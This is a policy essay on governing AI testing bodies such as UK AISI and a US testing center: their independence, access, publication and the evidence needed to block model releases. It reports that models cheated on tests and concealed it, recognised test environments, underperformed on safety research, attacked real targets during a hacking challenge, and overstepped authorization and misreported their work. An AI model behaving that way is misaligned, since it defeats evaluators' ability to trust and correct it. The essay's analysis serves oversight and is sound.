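From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s many critics doubted it could do both honestly. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned the emergency cooling systems it was defending. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office. Nuclear power development went to an energy agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

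The new regulator inherited the old one's staff and many of its habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Later critics complained that a regulator with no responsibility for energy supply was too slow to approve anything. Construction costs and weak demand also held back new reactors, so it is hard to say how much the regulator was to blame.

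This precedent fits the US center better than it fits AISI, because the center must test American models and also protect American AI companies from burdensome regulation abroad. Transformer reports that some lawmakers see a similar conflict in the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST to another Commerce office or a standalone agency within the department. Lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

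Moving the center to the Energy Department would be an odd way to protect its independence, because the department inherited the old nuclear commission's promotional role and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Congress could more quickly leave the center where it is and give its promotional duties to another office.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on expertise. The government had developed much of the reactor technology, so the new regulator could inherit experienced staff. AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and a regulator that kept its distance from them would have much more to learn. This is one reason to let testers work closely with companies, even if the people who impose penalties don't.

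### One agency for crash tests and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety agency that ABC News contrasted with AI testers, has always handled both testing and enforcement. It crash-tests cars, and it can order recalls and fine manufacturers. Its crash tests require little trust from carmakers because it buys the cars from dealers. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without the agency's approval.

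The arrangement has worked less well for faults that a crash test doesn't reveal. General Motors staff knew for about a decade about a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company recalled the cars in 2014 and eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths. The agency had twice considered investigating and decided against it, but it lacked information that General Motors held. The agency fined the company $35 million, which was the most the law then allowed but gave a company of that size almost no reason to disclose faults.

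A tester could copy the car agency's method of buying what it tests for AI models already on sale, and the US center does much the same with Chinese open-weight models. But it can't buy unreleased models, and developers don't sell versions without safeguards to ordinary customers. An AI agency that both tested and punished developers would depend on them for access to those models.

### The halt in the US center's reports

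The public now learns little of what companies tell the US center. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, part of its website that described the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. The following month, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered a pause in the center's public reports, according to Gizmodo. The order came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

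Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, though the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let the center keep working alongside the agency and publish its research where possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

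The halt was not total, because UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But its written findings did not name the American models used for comparison.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had blocked the assessment reports, removed the center's leaders and deleted the documents about its agreements. Most of the letter concerned Chinese models. Under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to test these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results as appropriate. According to press reports that Khanna cited, the center's latest evaluations no longer included such findings.

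Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker one for not disclosing whether the center tested a particular American model or whether the safeguards held. It hardly explains the missing findings on Chinese propaganda, which would not help a hacker. The center may have had too few people for that work, but nobody has said so publicly.

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law for documents about the administration's secret testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

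### The reporting line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center reported informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the center. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about risks such as bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who helped design the proposed clearinghouse for auditors, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge.

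In October a White House official told The Information that the center's leaders should be closer to the president's decisions on AI because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. Cairncross, who had helped stop the center's reports, was to be one of the supervisors of the three officials moving to the White House.

The case for the move is reasonable, because the center's tests seem to have counted for little when the administration blocked Mythos and Fable. Findings may do more good if they reach the president's advisers the same day than if they go into a report the advisers never read. Working closer to those advisers might also bring the center more money. According to FedScoop, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the third year running.

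Britain offers better evidence that a testing body can benefit from being close to the head of government. Within months of AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the Budget gave it another £120 million, though the summer's incidents might have persuaded the Treasury anyway. AISI also kept publishing after the move, including reports that embarrassed American developers, so a tester can work near a head of government without being silenced. The important difference is whether officials choose to stop a report, and the law in both countries leaves them free to do so.

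There is no public evidence that anyone in Washington has changed a test result. But officials have decided who leads the center and which findings the public can read. Testers who have seen this may soften their reports without being told to.

### AISI, Parliament and the companies

AISI was slow to answer to Parliament in 2026. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request. The date AISI then proposed fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne wrote. He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan, the AI minister.

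The committee did question AISI in October. The government was moving the institute between departments when the committee first asked, which may explain some of the delay. But the move also left the committee with a weaker claim to question the institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the business department and its associated public bodies, and AISI is now in the Cabinet Office. The committee can still question Narayan because he works for both departments.

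AISI's legal status limits what its staff can tell MPs. Under government guidance, civil servants who appear before select committees do so on behalf of their ministers. An AISI director who thought a minister had ignored a serious finding could not easily say so, whereas the head of a separate statutory body could.

AISI makes some of its advice public. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, the day Burnham discussed AI with senior MPs. Its publication is welcome, but is little evidence of what would happen to advice the prime minister wanted to keep private.

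Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a dependence on companies' goodwill, and its effects are harder to observe. Early in 2024, a Lords committee that was worried about close ties with companies asked for stronger governance in the science department and among regulators to prevent "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who talk to the same few companies every week, and who may work for one of them next, can come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable.

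AISI has published unflattering findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the companies have not captured it. Its silence about access is less reassuring, because the public learned from journalists, not from AISI, that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. AISI may have judged, perhaps correctly, that complaining publicly would make it harder to get the next model. But a tester that can't disclose when a company refuses it access hides both the refusal and the gap in its own testing.

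### Rules that would protect a tester

Reformers have four main safeguards to choose from. Few of the current proposals include them.

| Safeguard | Problem it would address | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Collin Burns's removal after four days | Absent from Obernolte's bill |
| Duty to publish | The June pause in the US center's reports | Tony Blair Institute's plan, for findings on compliance; optional in Obernolte's bill |
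| Separate funding | Budget cuts after an unwelcome finding | Proposed auditors' clearinghouse, through developers' fees |
| Reports to the legislature | AISI's slow response to MPs | UK cyber bill, for ministers' orders about suppliers |

A fixed term would help AISI more than the US center. A British minister would need a legal reason to dismiss a director whose term Parliament had set. In the United States, the president's power to remove officials has grown, and even clear rules may not protect them. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice. A fixed term would still be worth having because it makes a dismissal harder to justify.

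A duty to publish would probably do the most good. The law could require a short notice on the day a model goes on sale, stating which version the testers had, how long they had it and whether the safeguards held. In the example release, customers and likely targets would know by day 30 that the safeguards had failed the test. Details of the attack could wait until the developer had fixed the flaw. The law could require a minister who wanted to withhold the notice to issue a written order and send a copy to a committee of the legislature, in confidence if necessary. METR's November review of Anthropic used a similar rule for redactions.

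Separate funding matters less for now. Officials have interfered with the US center through appointments and publication, but no one is known to have cut a tester's budget because of a result. Obernolte's bill would leave the center dependent on yearly appropriations. A levy on developers would reduce that dependence, as long as the law fixed the amount and no company could lower it by complaining about a test.

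Reports to the legislature are the easiest safeguard to introduce. The British government's text on orders about suppliers already requires ministers to report to Parliament each year on their own decisions, but not on AISI's findings. A useful AISI report would list every model AISI had requested, when it received each one and which requests the developer had refused. With such a report, MPs would have learned about Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Parliament would also have to decide which committee receives the report, since the one that knows the subject best no longer oversees the department.

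Any law that adds a regulator also needs a rule about what information testers may pass to it. Obernolte's bill bans using information that developers share to regulate them. This helps developers speak openly, but it could also protect a developer that disclosed a serious flaw and then released the model without fixing it. A narrower rule would let the regulator see test results and anything the law required the developer to supply. It would still protect what engineers volunteer, unless the developer then ignored a problem they had disclosed.

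These safeguards mostly protect a tester from politicians and do much less to stop it from being lenient with a company to get access to its next model. A legal right to access would reduce that temptation, even if the company's engineers then volunteered a little less information.

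## Are the tests good enough to justify blocking a release?

Even an independent tester with full access may not have enough evidence to justify blocking a release, because its tests may be unreliable. A faulty test could lead a government to delay a release, losing the developer sales and depriving defenders of a useful tool, or it could let through a dangerous model that ends up harming other people.

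### What a test can and cannot establish

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break into a simulated network or that somebody can get past a safeguard. Another team can check the result by repeating it.

Testers learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one. The model may have had too little time or the wrong tools, or failed by chance. A model that normally succeeds at an attack one time in four would still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in eighteen, so ten failures hardly rule out that success rate. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, and that result would apply to only one attack in one setup.

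AISI's own results show how too few test runs can miss harmful behaviour. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In the cyber test seven months later, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. The earlier statement may have been accurate at the time, because the models had since improved and AISI had given them open internet access with some filters off. But at a rate of 10 in 122, a tester who ran the challenge only ten times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

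The evidence therefore supports a power to stop models better than a power to license them. A regulator can base an order to stop a model on a flaw that testers have demonstrated, but to grant a licence it must conclude that the model has no unacceptable flaws, which no current test can show.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which used short hacking puzzles like those in the o1 test. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

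The other kind of test used simulated networks. One was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that the institutes later used to test Kimi K3. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, which capped how much work the model could do. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

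Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

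In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model.

| Simulated network | Version reported in April | Version reported in May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck alone could explain the improvement on The Last Ones. But the April finding that the model could attack a weakly defended network still held in May, while the finding that it couldn't finish Cooling Tower lasted about a month. An official who had approved the model in April because of that failure would have relied on evidence that soon stopped applying.

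### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors gave the prime minister a broader warning in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that capabilities were advancing rapidly, and that there was evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day and added, according to the transcript Byrne published, that this prospect seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months".

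The directors thought AI's abilities may outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues as it is, though they stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

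AISI's measurements support the letter's claim about speed, at least for hacking. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would take, and counts a model as reliable at a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast. If the length did keep doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months, which is how long most of the SAFE AI draft would take to come into force.

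A minister couldn't use this letter to hold back a particular model, because its judgement is about the direction of the whole field and is explicitly uncertain. The letter matters more for deciding who should have to prove what. If there is no reliable evidence that present safety methods will work on much more capable systems, a developer can't produce that evidence either.

### Where the tests fall short

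#### Short testing periods

AISI has sometimes had too little time to run its full set of tests. This mainly weakens a result that shows no problems, because testers might have found a way past the safeguards with more time. If they break a safeguard in the time they have, the short testing period hardly matters.

A rushed finding can still be wrong, because testers also need time to check for mistakes. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, which means completing a task in an unintended way, such as by exploiting a fault in the test. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. Someone therefore has to examine what a model did before a government relies on its high score.

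#### Models that recognise a test

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an AI agent in a closed test environment to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. AISI reported that, despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

An OpenAI researcher goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that testers are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. This is one insider's judgement, but more testing time would not solve the problem it describes.

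The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that gets through a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. But a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model can perform below its ability on one kind of work, testers have to consider whether it did so on others.

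Developers could use the same point to defend a model that attacked a simulated company, arguing that it had recognised the simulation and would not attack a real one. The ten runs in AISI's incident make that argument harder to accept.

#### Results that depend on effort

The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Its estimates for long tasks are also uncertain because they rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI later found that raising computing limits changes a model's measured ability and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

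Two honest testers could therefore give the same model quite different scores. How much effort testers should put in depends on which attackers the government is worried about, because a hostile state can spend far more on an attack than a petty criminal can. The law would have to specify which kind of attacker the tests should assume, or at least who makes that decision.

#### Changes after release

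Mythos Preview improved while keeping the same name, and users of open-weight models can share modified copies, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out.

An approval should therefore apply to one version and expire when the model changes significantly. Anthropic proposed in June that the government be able to reverse a deployment as well as block it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Reversing a deployment would help if a hosted model became more dangerous after launch.

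### What a legal order would need

A test result alone can't tell a government whether to stop a model. A law would also have to settle four other things.

#### A threshold

Somebody has to decide which result is bad enough to block a release, preferably before seeing the model. The rule would have to specify the tasks, the token limit, the number of attempts and the version, as well as the score. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for the same model on expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite. The difference may come from the choice of tasks. But if a law set the limit at "70% on AISI's expert tasks", the model would be over it on one figure and under it on the other.

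Many proposed thresholds are meant to determine whose models the government should examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) favors a threshold based on spending over one based on computing power alone, partly because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it. A spending threshold would be a sensible way to choose which companies to test, but it doesn't specify which test results should stop a release.

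The threshold is even less clear for AI that improves AI. Jackson (2026) asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell ordinary AI development from true self-improvement. A regulator would need an answer before it could enforce a limit.

A good threshold would also account for what attackers can already get. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. Blocking a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few extra months, which helps only if they use the time to fix their systems.

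#### A burden of proof

The law has to say who must prove what, and how convincingly. The standard should depend on how much the order would cost. Let p be the chance that a delay would prevent serious harm, H the size of that harm and C the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile when:

pH > C

Suppose the harm would cost $1 billion. A two-week delay that costs $50 million is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the harm, while a long ban that costs $800 million needs more than an 80% chance. Testers can often support a claim that the chance is above 5%, but will rarely be able to support a claim that it is above 80%. The July FRONTIER Act roughly followed this logic by setting a lower standard for provisional orders than for final ones.

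Nobody can estimate these sums precisely, and C includes harm to people other than the developer. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to unblock the model, partly because defenders needed it to patch network vulnerabilities.

#### An appeal

A developer can't contest a finding it isn't allowed to see, and AISI keeps the details of its tests confidential. Security agencies have even more to keep secret. A court could appoint experts with security clearances to repeat the test on the same version of the model. Repeating one attack should take days, so the appeal need not last months.

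In August, a group of US senators told the administration that rigorous, predictable evaluation of frontier models requires a law. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked for an unclassified account of current policy, with a classified annex if necessary. An order blocking a model's release could follow the same format, so the public would know the reason without learning how an attack worked.

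#### A time limit

The government's action in June took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Such an order needs an end date because the evidence for it goes out of date. The developer may repair the flaw, or an open-weight model may reach the same level of capability. The order should lapse unless the testers examine the repaired version and still find a serious problem. Without that rule, a testing delay could keep a safe model off the market.

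### How OpenAI stopped its own model

The clearest case so far of a company stopping a release because of its own tests involved no regulator. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could do more complex tasks with less human help.

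Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI could stop the model without proving that a disaster was coming. The government would have struggled to do the same under the July FRONTIER Act, because overstepping instructions and misreporting work are far from an imminent catastrophe. A company can act within a day and on weaker evidence than a court would accept.

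This shows that test results can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence on whether voluntary decisions are enough. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and it could have released the model anyway. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor behaved badly, and here the predecessor was presumably GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

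The decision may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it first appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, was already discussing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 19 November, about seven weeks later. A company with no replacement coming, or with a rival about to overtake it, might decide differently. Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how confident they were that developers' safety tests were robust enough. OpenAI's decision was a good one, but a single case at one company doesn't answer that question.

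### Premature powers, or a burden on the developer

People draw opposite conclusions from the weakness of the tests. Some think it is too early to give anyone the power to block a release. Scores change with the token limit, models cheat, and nobody has agreed on a threshold, so an official could justify blocking or approving almost any model. They think governments should pay for better tests first and decide on powers when the results are more reliable.

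This is a good argument against writing detailed pass marks into an act of Parliament or Congress, but a weaker one against giving an institute any power to block a release. The company selling each model now decides whether to release it, using the same imperfect tests, and waiting for better tests leaves that decision with the company. The tests may not catch up with the models either, because AISI already finds that the newest models reach the limits of its short cyber tasks.

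Others conclude that the developer should have to prove that its model is safe, because it knows the model best, has the most time with it and profits from the release. This would also give the developer a reason to allow testers more time, whereas it benefits when they run out of time if the government has to prove danger. The MONITOR Act would move toward putting the burden of proof on developers by requiring approval before release.

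One way to do this is with a safety case, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the strongest models can no longer make that argument. They have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold, which is much harder to show.

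A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban on the strongest models. Even METR, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, didn't think the company had ruled out misalignment. AISI's letter suggests that no developer could currently meet a demanding standard for substantially more capable systems. ControlAI might welcome a ban, but legislators should know that such a rule may have that effect before they vote for it.

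The burden of proof could instead shift as the evidence comes in. In the example release, the government would first have to show that the safeguards fail, which its testers have done by day 12. The developer would then have 18 days to show that a repaired version withstands the same attack and reasonable variations on it. If it couldn't, a short order would hold the model back after day 30. The developer would have to prove only that it had fixed a known flaw, which a test can check.
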